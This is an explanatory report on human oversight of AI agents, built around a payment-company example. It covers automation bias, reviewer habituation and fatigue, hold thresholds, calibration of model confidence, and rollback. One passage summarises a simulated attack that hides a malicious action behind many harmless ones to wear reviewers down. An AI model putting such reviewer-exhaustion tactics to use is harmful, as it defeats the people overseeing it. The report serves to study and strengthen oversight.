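Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, and in each group at least 84% of the people asked to approve a call to the airport about the flight did so, perhaps because they found the call helpful. But participants in the rules group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so reviewers' sense of control is not a reliable measure of what they stop.

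The simulated day involved no real money or data, and participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. A company that wants its rules to reduce the burden on reviewers should write rules that specify what to do. "Ask about new bank accounts" creates another review, whereas with "never pay a new account until someone has phoned the supplier", the agent and the reviewer know what has to happen first.

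### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output even when better information contradicts it. It can lead reviewers to make errors of commission, such as approving a wrong account number because the agent supplied it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a duplicate invoice because the screen didn't flag it.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), the strongest recent review, covers 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, about a third of them in healthcare. In one study, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among the most experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

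*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives reasons for caution about those figures. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The study therefore shows how people can respond when an apparently reliable system begins to fail, but it doesn't measure how often radiologists miss errors at work.

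Romeo and Conti include studies that found no sign of automation bias. In one, participants mainly followed an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities, which the researchers called selective adherence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result. Payment reviewers are closer to the experts, but a reviewer with a long queue may have an incentive to finish quickly.

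A reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports on a trial in which physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Physicians who never saw the AI's diagnosis made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both people and software, and the detection rate includes those misses. Even if the payment company eliminated automation bias, its reviewers would still approve some convincing forgeries.

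Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations, a popular remedy, often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions, and that very technical or very simple ones can increase misplaced trust. Making people do some of the work first looks more promising. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, measures such as having participants decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers, though participants liked them less. Kupfer and colleagues found that warning people about possible errors made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

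The payment company could at first hide the account number the agent provided and ask the reviewer to enter the number from the supplier's confirmed record. The software would then compare the two. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but the reviewer can't complete it without looking at the record.

Such a measure only helps reviewers who haven't looked at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes "weak" bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence, from "strong" bias, in which they know about contrary evidence but follow the system anyway. If a reviewer knows that an account number is wrong and still approves the payment, the company should ask whether the reviewer felt free to refuse.

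### Habit or justified trust

Reviewers may also approve more often as they get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, over about seven months. They split each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal groups. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. The rise from the first half of each person's reviews to the second was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. These rates are low because many reviews end in a comment that neither approves nor rejects the change.

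In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose, so there is no sign of a general loss of standards. The median size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so simpler changes probably don't explain the rise.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which people pay less attention to something the more often they see it, fits the evidence best. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. But many comments point out faults, so if the agents' code improved, one would expect more approvals and fewer comments even from reviewers who read as carefully as before.

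Response times don't resolve the question either, because they include the time a proposal spent waiting and so don't show how long anyone looked at the code. The median was 3.9 hours in reviewers' early reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that better agents alone didn't cause the rise in approval. Experienced reviewers may still have received better code, for instance because they had learned to give the agents clearer instructions.

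The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. A much better test would compare how often approved changes later caused faults. If the fault rate stayed the same while approvals rose, the reviewers' trust was probably justified.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Less scrutiny could be reasonable for an agent that can only edit copies of files. The same paper cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests they should have refused.

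Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. The payment company would have to choose carefully how long a run should trigger that second look. Because 86% of its holds are correct, even a perfect reviewer has about a 22% chance of approving any given ten in a row, but only about a 1% chance of approving 30. If the company buys a better agent, long runs will become normal, and it will have to raise the threshold.

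### When more holds let more errors through

Tired reviewers create a problem that hiring careful people can't fully solve. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable at first and becomes less so after a certain number of reviews. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far, *C* is the reviewer's capacity and *r*ₘᵢₙ is a minimum, which Turan sets at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

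Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and Turan varied the score above which the gate held an action.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to hold | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the gate holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
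| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |

If an approval gate holds very few requests, dangerous ones go through unreviewed, but if it holds every request, the harmless ones tire the reviewer, who then approves more of the dangerous ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the result shows only what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. The formula also makes it almost inevitable that holding everything will perform badly. The high percentages also reflect the difficult test set. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. The three "reviewers" who labelled the set for comparison were language models playing different characters, and their labels agreed only moderately about what was risky.

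Even so, the formula shows how false holds could lead the reviewer to miss more wrong payments. If the payment company's reviewer had a capacity of 25 and started fresh each morning, the average detection rate over 57 holds would be about 81%. If the screen flagged 10% of correct payments and held 107 payments a day, the rate would fall to about 53%. The reviewer would then stop about four of the eight wrong payments in the queue, down from six or seven. The queue would also be longer, as described in the previous section.

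A fraudster could exploit the same weakness. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. A gate that holds 88% of routine actions approves the malicious one 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. One that holds only 26% of routine actions stops it until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless ones. Because the second gate only delays the attack, the payment company should also limit how many unusual invoices one supplier can submit in a day.

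Turan intends the model for judgements without a clear right answer. The payment company usually finds out later whether a payment was wrong, so it can compare the errors its reviewers approve in the first and last hours of the day instead of assuming a fatigue curve.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He argues that relying on reviewers can do harm even when everyone means well, because people generally can't do what the policies ask, and the policies legitimise flawed systems by giving a false sense of security. An agency can defend software it should never have adopted by pointing to the clerk who makes the final decision, and then blame the clerk when the software is wrong.

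There is good evidence for the first criticism. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had taken part in them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, though, and worse when the AI was better. A payment reviewer who can phone the supplier has information that the agent lacks, while one who only rereads the invoice may add little.

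One reply to Green is that imperfect reviewers still prevent harm. Removing the payment company's reviewers because they miss a quarter of the errors would let the other three-quarters through. This is a reason to keep reviewers for a system worth using, but it doesn't answer the charge that having reviewers helps bad systems win approval. Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, and would have remained so however many errors a clerk caught.

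Another reply is to accept that reviewers are fallible and try to design institutions around that. The legal scholar Johann Laux does this in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), borrowing from the ways democracies limit and check officials they don't fully trust. EU lawmakers made a smaller concession with a rule about keeping overseers alert to over-trust, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the law explicitly names automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues' result suggests that warnings can encourage checking, but a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still miss the error.

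Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. This is a demanding standard, but showing that oversight works is close to ordinary testing. A benefits office could measure its clerks' detection rate on realistic cases before launch and abandon the plan if the rate was too low. Green's criticism applies more strongly to that office than to the payment company, which loses its own money when its reviewers fail and so has a reason to check how well they do.

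### The detection rate in the running example

From here on, the example assumes that the payment company's reviewers have a detection rate of 75% and, for simplicity, that they release every correct payment. The 75% is invented. It is close to the 75.8% that volunteers achieved with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but their task was too different to confirm it.

| Each day | If reviewers stopped every held error | At a 75% detection rate |
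|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that reviewers stop | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong payments that reviewers approve | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong payments that the screen never holds | 2 | 2 |
| Loss prevented, at $900 each | $7,200 | $5,400 |
| Loss remaining, at $900 each | $1,800 | $3,600 |

The gate therefore stops 6 of the 10 wrong payments. It is still worth having, since false holds cost $990 a day, or $165 for each wrong payment stopped. Perfect reviewers would stop two more errors a day, while a perfect screen with the same reviewers would stop 1.5 more, because the reviewers would approve a quarter of the extra errors it found.

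## Setting the threshold for a hold

The payment company should hold a payment when the loss that the hold is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the hold.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong, *h* the cost of a hold, *d* the reviewers' detection rate and *m* the loss that remains after an attempted rollback. Releasing the payment costs *pm* on average. Holding it costs *h*, plus *m* whenever the payment is wrong and the reviewer approves it anyway, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*m*. Holding is therefore cheaper if:

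*h* + *p*(1 − *d*)*m* < *pm*

This simplifies to:

*p* > *h* / (*d* × *m*)

In the running example, a hold costs $20, reviewers stop 75% of the wrong payments they see, and a missed error costs $900 after rollback.

| Situation | Calculation | Hold threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The company can recover nothing | $20 / (0.75 × $2,000) | 1.3% |
| Rollback cuts the loss to $900 | $20 / (0.75 × $900) | 3.0% |
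| Rollback works, but reviewers catch only 45% of errors | $20 / (0.45 × $900) | 4.9% |

With rollback, the company should hold a payment even if it is 96% likely to be correct. The last row calls for fewer holds because a hold helps only if the reviewer notices the error, so each hold is worth less when reviewers are poor. A manager who responds to missed errors by holding more payments could therefore lose money. It would be better to improve what reviewers see, since 45% is the share of errors that volunteers stopped in the earlier experiment when the screen showed them only a short description.

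The formula uses a cost of $20 for every hold, although delaying a wrong payment does no harm. Counting only the $6 of reviewing time for holds on wrong payments would lower the threshold from 3.0% to 2.9%.

It also assumes that reviewers release every correct payment. If they refuse a share *w* of the correct payments they see, and each wrongful refusal costs *k*, the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*h* + *wk*) / (*dm* + *wk*)

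If reviewers refused one correct payment in ten at a cost of $100 each, the threshold would rise from 3.0% to 4.4%. If each wrongful refusal cost $2,000, the threshold would be 25%. A refusal could plausibly cost that much if it leaves someone without income, so a benefits office shouldn't copy a threshold from a finance department.

The threshold also depends on the size of the payment. Half of the $20 is the average early-payment discount that a hold loses, which grows with the invoice. For a $200 payment, a hold costs $11 and a missed error $180, so the threshold is 8.1%. For a $50,000 payment, a hold costs $260 and a missed error $20,100, so the threshold is 1.7%. The threshold hardly falls further for larger payments, because the cost of delay grows along with the possible loss.

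### Chow, Elkan and the cost of each outcome

The idea comes from research on pattern recognition, where a program reading printed characters might pass an unclear one to a person instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting such cases and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on costs. The simplest form of that version rejects a case when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The payment company's formula is the same, except that it allows for reviewers who miss errors.

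Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a more general rule that starts from the cost of all four possible outcomes. For the payment company, releasing a correct payment costs nothing, holding a correct one costs $20 and releasing a wrong one costs $900. Holding a wrong one costs $245, which is $20 plus a one-in-four chance of losing $900. Elkan's threshold is the extra cost of holding a correct payment, divided by the sum of that and the extra cost of releasing a wrong one:

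20 / (20 + 900 − 245) = 3.0%

In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $2,000 payment if it is above 2.9%.

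Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The payment company would make this mistake if it counted a missed error as a $900 loss and a stopped error as a $900 gain. Stopping an error only avoids the loss, so the company would be counting the same $900 twice, which would halve the threshold to 1.5%.

Organisations need to choose a threshold themselves rather than rely on a software default. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the default cut-off is a probability of 50%, which the documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal". With that default, the payment company would release a payment that had a 40% chance of being wrong.

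### Two changes to the screen

A company that doesn't trust its probabilities can still test a change of setting by counting the extra errors and extra correct payments it would hold. Suppose the payment company's screen would hold 6.5 of the ten daily errors if it flagged 2% of correct payments, 8 if it flagged 5%, and 8.5 if it flagged 10%.

| Each day | From 2% to 5% | From 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
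| Extra correct payments held | 29.7 | 49.5 |
| Extra wrong payments held | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the extra holds, at $20 | $624 | $1,000 |
| Extra wrong payments that reviewers stop | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Loss prevented without rollback, at $2,000 | $2,250 | $750 |
| Net result without rollback | $1,626 gain | $250 loss |
| Loss prevented with rollback, at $900 | $1,013 | $338 |
| Net result with rollback | $389 gain | $663 loss |

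With or without rollback, moving to 5% saves money and moving to 10% doesn't. Of the payments that the first change adds to the queue, 4.8% are wrong, which is above both thresholds (1.3% and 3.0%). Of those that the second change adds, 1.0% are wrong, which is below both. If reviewers caught only 45% of errors, even the first change would lose about $17 a day.

The company has to judge each change by what it adds, because the gate as a whole would still look profitable at 10%, preventing about $5,740 of losses a day for $2,150 in holds. A manager who checked only those totals might approve the change and miss that the company would be $663 a day better off at 5%.

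### Making the scores calibrated

The formula works only with calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

To calibrate its screen, the company needs past payments with known outcomes that it didn't use to build the screen. It compares the raw scores with how often payments with those scores were wrong. If 30 of 1,000 payments that scored 10% were wrong, the software should convert 10% to 3%. In practice, the company fits one curve to all the scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and temperature scaling uses a single number to make every score more or less extreme. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never goes down as the raw score rises, but it needs more data. The company then checks the result on another set of payments.

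Developers often train a screen on equal numbers of right and wrong examples because real errors are rare, but this inflates the scores. If only 1% of real payments are wrong, a payment with a true risk of 3% will score about 75%. Elkan recommends training on the data as it is and applying the costs afterwards, but also gives a formula for correcting scores when the overall error rate changes.

The company can use the same formula when it buys a better agent. If the share of wrong payments falls from 1% to 0.1%, a payment that used to score 5% should score about 0.5%, and the company can release it. This assumes that the remaining errors look like the old ones. A better agent may make only subtle mistakes, so the company should recalibrate as soon as it has enough new outcomes.

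### Checking the scores

A common check is expected calibration error. The company sorts payments into bands by score, finds the gap between each band's average score and the share of its payments that were wrong, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more payments. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each payment's score and its outcome, counting a wrong payment as 1 and a correct one as 0. Lower values are better on both measures.

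Neither is enough alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score can have a calibration error of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. If the payment company's screen scored every payment 1%, it would be perfectly calibrated and its Brier score would look good at 0.0099, but it would never hold anything. The company therefore also needs to measure ranking, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong payment scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

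Researchers often use ten equal bands, which would be too wide here. The company releases a payment scored at 1% and holds one scored at 9%, but both would fall into the same band. The company needs narrow bands around 3%, with many payments in each. Even with 1,000 payments in a band where the true error rate is 3%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 4%.

### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

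The company could also ask the agent how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 11 models. The models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. In one test, they had to guess a person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they reported 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount wouldn't correct the scores, because it would worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

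Some newer models do better on simple questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, including the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A company that switches to a cheaper model can't assume that its old calibration still holds.

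Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than an agent's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks. Another agent built on the same model then reviewed each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
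| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01, but it can't improve the ranking because it keeps the scores in the same order. The scores barely separated good work from bad, so after recalibration most tasks would have nearly the same probability, and a gate using them would hold almost everything or almost nothing. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs seemed to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

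Training can improve an agent's calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent when its confidence matched whether it eventually completed a simulated household task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and remained much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. A payment agent trained this way might assign low confidence to handwritten invoices in general but be unable to identify the ones it had misread.

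Other signals may be more useful than the model's own estimate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models' stated confidence is near maximum whether they are right or wrong, and that the spread of probabilities over the possible next words is a better guide. Hathidara found the same before training, but after training this signal did worse than chance in two of three environments. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), by researchers at Salesforce, used a simple model that draws on data from an agent's whole run, and it beat the alternatives tested on eight benchmarks. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's self-assessment becomes less reliable when conditions change.

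The payment company can use the agent's stated confidence as one input to its screen, along with facts such as whether the bank account is new, and calibrate the combined score against its own payments. It shouldn't compare the agent's "97% sure" directly with a 3% threshold.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Calibration requires knowing which past payments were wrong, but if a reviewer refuses a payment, the company may never learn whether it was correct. Lenders likewise can't observe whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid, and employers can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

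Recalibrating without the refused payments makes risky payments look safe. Suppose a company held 100 payments of one kind, eight of which were wrong. Reviewers refused six of the wrong payments and released the other two along with the 92 correct ones. If the company recalibrated using only the 94 released payments, it would estimate the risk at 2.1%, below the 3.0% threshold. It would then stop holding such payments, and in a similar batch all eight errors would go through.

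Treating every refusal as a confirmed error causes the opposite problem. If reviewers distrust invoices from a certain country and refuse 40 out of 100 when only ten are wrong, the new screen will estimate the risk at 40%. It will hold more of these invoices, the reviewers will refuse many of them, and the records will seem to confirm the prejudice.

One remedy is to release a few low-risk cases at random, without a review, and record the outcomes. At the payment company, a hold on a $2,000 payment with a 4% chance of error prevents an average loss of $27 and costs $20, so skipping it costs the company an average of $7. Five random releases a day would cost about $8,750 a year and provide the outcomes of 1,250 payments, about 50 of them wrong. Software has to select the payments, because a reviewer would tend to pick the ones that looked safest. If it releases one eligible payment in ten,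 each released payment should count ten times in the calibration, to represent itself and the nine that reviewers handled.

Random release is unacceptable if an error would seriously harm someone else. No employer should dismiss people at random to test its software. A benefits office can instead test its system by continuing to pay a few claimants flagged for suspension, since the office then bears the cost of any mistake.

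For cases that are too risky to release, a second reviewer can investigate without knowing the score or the first reviewer's decision. At the payment company, that person might phone the supplier to check whether a refused invoice was genuine. Agreement between the two reviewers doesn't prove they are right, as the Citibank case showed. The company should also wait before treating a released payment as correct, because it may take weeks to discover a fraud.

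### When reviewers have limited time

The threshold applies only when a reviewer is free to take another case at a cost of $20. When the queue is full, each new hold displaces another. If the displaced hold would have saved the company $30 after costs, the new hold really costs $50, and the threshold rises to 7.4%.

A company short of reviewers should rank payments by how much a review would save, not by the probability of error alone. Reviewing a $200 payment with a 20% chance of error saves about $16 on average, after subtracting the cost of the hold. Reviewing a $10,000 payment with a 4% chance of error saves about $63, so the larger payment should go first.

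More holds may also make reviewers less accurate. If 107 holds a day reduced their detection rate to 53%, as in the fatigue model described earlier, the threshold would rise to 4.2%. A higher threshold would in turn reduce the number of holds, so the company has to adjust the two together.

An ordinary screen estimates how likely the agent is to be wrong. Methods known as "learning to defer" also use records of reviewers' past decisions to predict whether a person would do better, and they hold a case only if the expected improvement justifies the review. They can let a doubtful payment through if reviewers would be just as likely to misjudge it.

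Even a simple version could change the payment company's policy substantially. Suppose its reviewers stop 85% of duplicate payments and 60% of frauds. If suppliers refund duplicates in full, a missed duplicate costs only the $100 recovery attempt, while a missed fraud costs $2,100. The threshold would be 24% for a suspected duplicate but 1.6% for a suspected fraud, because stopping a fraud saves far more, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

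These methods need outcomes for cases that reviewers have judged, including cases the company wouldn't normally send them. They also need retraining when the reviewers change. Predictions for individual reviewers would be especially unreliable at first, because each reviewer sees few errors. A company with four reviewers would probably do better to estimate rates for a few broad kinds of error.

### Changing the AI's authority over time

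Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting how much authority an AI system has as evidence about it builds up. The organisation takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an established process, with the AI's weight set between 0 and 1. For example, if the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the established process recommends 40% and the AI's weight is 0.25, the fund puts 50% into shares.

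The policy uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of current conditions. It then calculates "Belief-at-Risk", which rises when that estimate is uncertain, has changed sharply or points to large losses. A higher value increases the penalty for giving the AI authority. The policy chooses the weight by balancing the expected return against this and other penalties, taking later decisions into account.

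Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets. The policy scored best on Dixon's measure of good governance when the AI was unstable, improving or reliable. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulls decisions back towards the established process did slightly better. The measure penalises much the same things as the policy does, so the comparison is somewhat biased in the policy's favour.

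In a replay of historical market data, the policy improved the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) from 0.83 to 0.99 when the AI was unreliable, but cut it from 1.56 to 0.39 when the AI was reliable. When Dixon improved the AI's evidence in another test, the policy raised the AI's average authority from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The policy responds to evidence, but the replay gives little reason to expect it to make better decisions overall.

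The payment company can update its estimate of the agent's error rate by taking a weighted average of its earlier estimate and the newly observed rate. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 1% and gives this the weight of 1,000 payments. If a new version of the agent makes 30 errors in its first 1,000 payments, the estimate rises to 40 errors in 2,000, or 2%. With Elkan's correction, a payment that would have scored 2% now scores about 4%, so the company holds it.

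### Fixed rules that always hold

A fixed rule holds every action of a certain kind, whatever its score. The payment company already has one for payments over $50,000. Such rules are easy to explain and check, and an agent can't persuade anyone to make an exception. They are also blunt, since the company's rule holds a payment of $50,001 but not one of $49,999.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested rules of this kind at the bank Santander's AI laboratory. They gave a language model 300 invented banking cases and a written policy, and had it approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each one. They then added fixed rules outside the model's control. One escalated every case with an insider-dealing flag, for example, and another deferred any case with too much missing information. The system also checked the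 quality of the model's reasons and made it generate several options before choosing.

| | Written policy only | With fixed rules and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 42% | 91% |
| Deferrals that told the reviewer nothing useful | 27% | 7% |

The improvement in deferrals came from the one-third of cases that the fixed rules decided. The researchers automatically gave these deferrals perfect marks because their standard wording includes the exact reason for the hold. When the model wrote the reasons itself, about 41% of its deferrals were still uninformative. In the ordinary cases, the difference between the two systems on this measure was not statistically significant, because the model with only a written policy deferred so few of them.

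Even if the rules had corrected an error in every case they decided, accuracy would have risen only to about 75%, so the other controls must have helped too. The test also suited fixed rules, because the researchers used rules about risk scores, flags and missing information to define the correct answers. When they removed information from the cases, accuracy fell to 39% with the controls and 33% without them. The deferrals still scored well, which shows that a rule can give a clear reason for a hold without improving the final decision.

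The study used one model and didn't compare fixed rules with a calibrated score, so it can't show which is better. It does support moving a rule from the model's instructions into ordinary software when the model might apply it loosely. The payment company can use such rules for the few conditions that always require human approval, and the score for everything else.

Suppose a fixed rule holds 20 payments a day and only 1% of them are wrong. Each hold costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $6.75, so the rule costs the company $265 a day more than it saves. That may be worth paying if the rule protects against a kind of fraud that the score doesn't yet detect, but someone should be able to name that kind of fraud.

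### Harms that should not have a price

The threshold formula needs a figure for the loss. Many people would object to putting a figure on a wrongful dismissal, or on a claimant going without medicine after a mistaken benefit suspension. They might accept that such harms can't always be prevented but deny that an office may trade them against its own savings. The person harmed didn't agree to the trade and gets none of the savings.

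Holding every suspension under a fixed rule avoids this objection, because nobody has to decide what a claimant's hardship is worth before a person looks at the case. But the reviews cost money, and paying for them implicitly puts a price on preventing a wrong suspension. Suppose a benefits office's AI system proposes 100 suspensions a day, of which two are wrong. Each review takes half an hour and costs $30, and reviewers stop 75% of the wrong suspensions they review.

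| Policy | Reviews per day | Cost per day | Wrongful suspensions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the 20 riskiest, which include 1.6 of the errors | 20 | $600 | 1.2 |
| Hold all 100 | 100 | $3,000 | 1.5 |

The fixed rule costs an extra $2,400 a day and prevents 0.3 more wrongful suspensions a day, or $8,000 for each one prevented. An economist might say that the office has implicitly valued the harm at $8,000 or more. A supporter of the rule can reply that paying to meet a duty doesn't mean the office would accept money to breach it, just as a court pays for hearings without treating the sum as the value of a fair trial. This reply is sound as long as the office can afford the rule.

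The rule is harder to defend when the extra reviews harm other people. The 80 additional reviews take 40 staff hours a day. If the same staff also process new claims, people will wait longer for their first payment, and some of them may go without medicine too. The office then has to compare the hardship on both sides.

The rule could even protect fewer of the people it is meant for. If reviewing five times as many cases reduced the detection rate from 75% to 50%, the office would stop one wrongful suspension a day, compared with 1.2 if it held only the riskiest cases. An office that wants a person to check every suspension therefore has to hire enough reviewers to check each one properly, or limit how many suspensions the system may propose in a day.

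## Deciding when to roll back

A hold threshold applies to one payment at a time, before it goes out. Some faults are discovered only after they have affected many payments. Suppose the payment company gives its agent a new rule for reading account numbers on invoices. By early afternoon the agent has made 400 payments under the rule. The bank then reports that two of them went to accounts whose holders' names don't match the suppliers'. Both invoices printed the account number across two lines. The rule may be faulty, or the invoices may have contained mistakes.

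### Stop, reverse or correct

The company can stop the agent from making more payments under the rule, try to reverse the payments already made, or correct forward, which means leaving a payment in place and fixing the error with a further action. For example, if the agent paid $1,800 on a $2,000 invoice, the company could reverse the payment by recalling the $1,800 and starting again, or correct forward by sending the missing $200.

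Stopping usually comes first because it prevents the damage from growing while staff find out what happened, and the company can end the stop as soon as they know. If staff start recalling payments while the agent is still using the rule, it will keep making payments that they have to recall. Like a hold, the stop should cover as little as possible, so here the company could stop only the invoices with split account numbers.

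For some decisions, though, stopping does harm, as with holds on benefit payments. A benefits office that suspected a fault should stop the system from suspending payments but keep paying claimants. Stopping partway through a job can also be worse than finishing it. If the agent ordering office chairs stopped just after paying the deposit, the company would have spent $500 with no delivery booked. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a safe stop for each kind of action. For a supplier payment, a safe stop leaves the invoice unpaid in a queue that someone is watching.

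### Releasing to a small group first

Software teams face the same choice whenever they update a live service, and many limit the risk with a "canary" release. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how a team gives the new version to a small part of the service (the canary) and compares it with the rest (the control group). If the canary's error rate is too far above the control group's, the software pauses the release and rolls it back, or calls a person. A version that fails 20% of requests would cause a 20% error rate if everyone received it at once, but an overall error rate of only 1% if it received 5% of traffic.

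A control group matters because conditions change over time. A team that compares Monday's errors with Sunday's may blame the new version for a difference between weekdays and weekends. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a stricter comparison: the company starts fresh copies of both the old and the new software and runs them side by side. This helps because a program that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for days.

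*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that checks every change to Meta's live software. Each check combines a measurement, a limit and a list of the release stages at which it applies. The limit can be fixed, such as an error rate below 1%, or relative to a control group. Relative limits work better for slow or traffic-dependent faults because daily and weekly patterns affect both groups. Some checks don't run on the smallest canary releases, where a few chance errors could look like a fault. When a check fails, most of Meta's release systems automatically return to the previous version, while others pause and alert an engineer.

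The payment company could apply its new rule to a random 5% of payments, or 50 a day. If the rule got 10% of payments wrong, about five wrong payments would go out each day, compared with 100 under a full release. Since a misdirected payment may not be discovered for weeks, the company could watch for early signs, such as mismatched names, or have someone phone all 50 suppliers before the money leaves. At six minutes a call, that would take five hours a day, which is manageable for a short trial.

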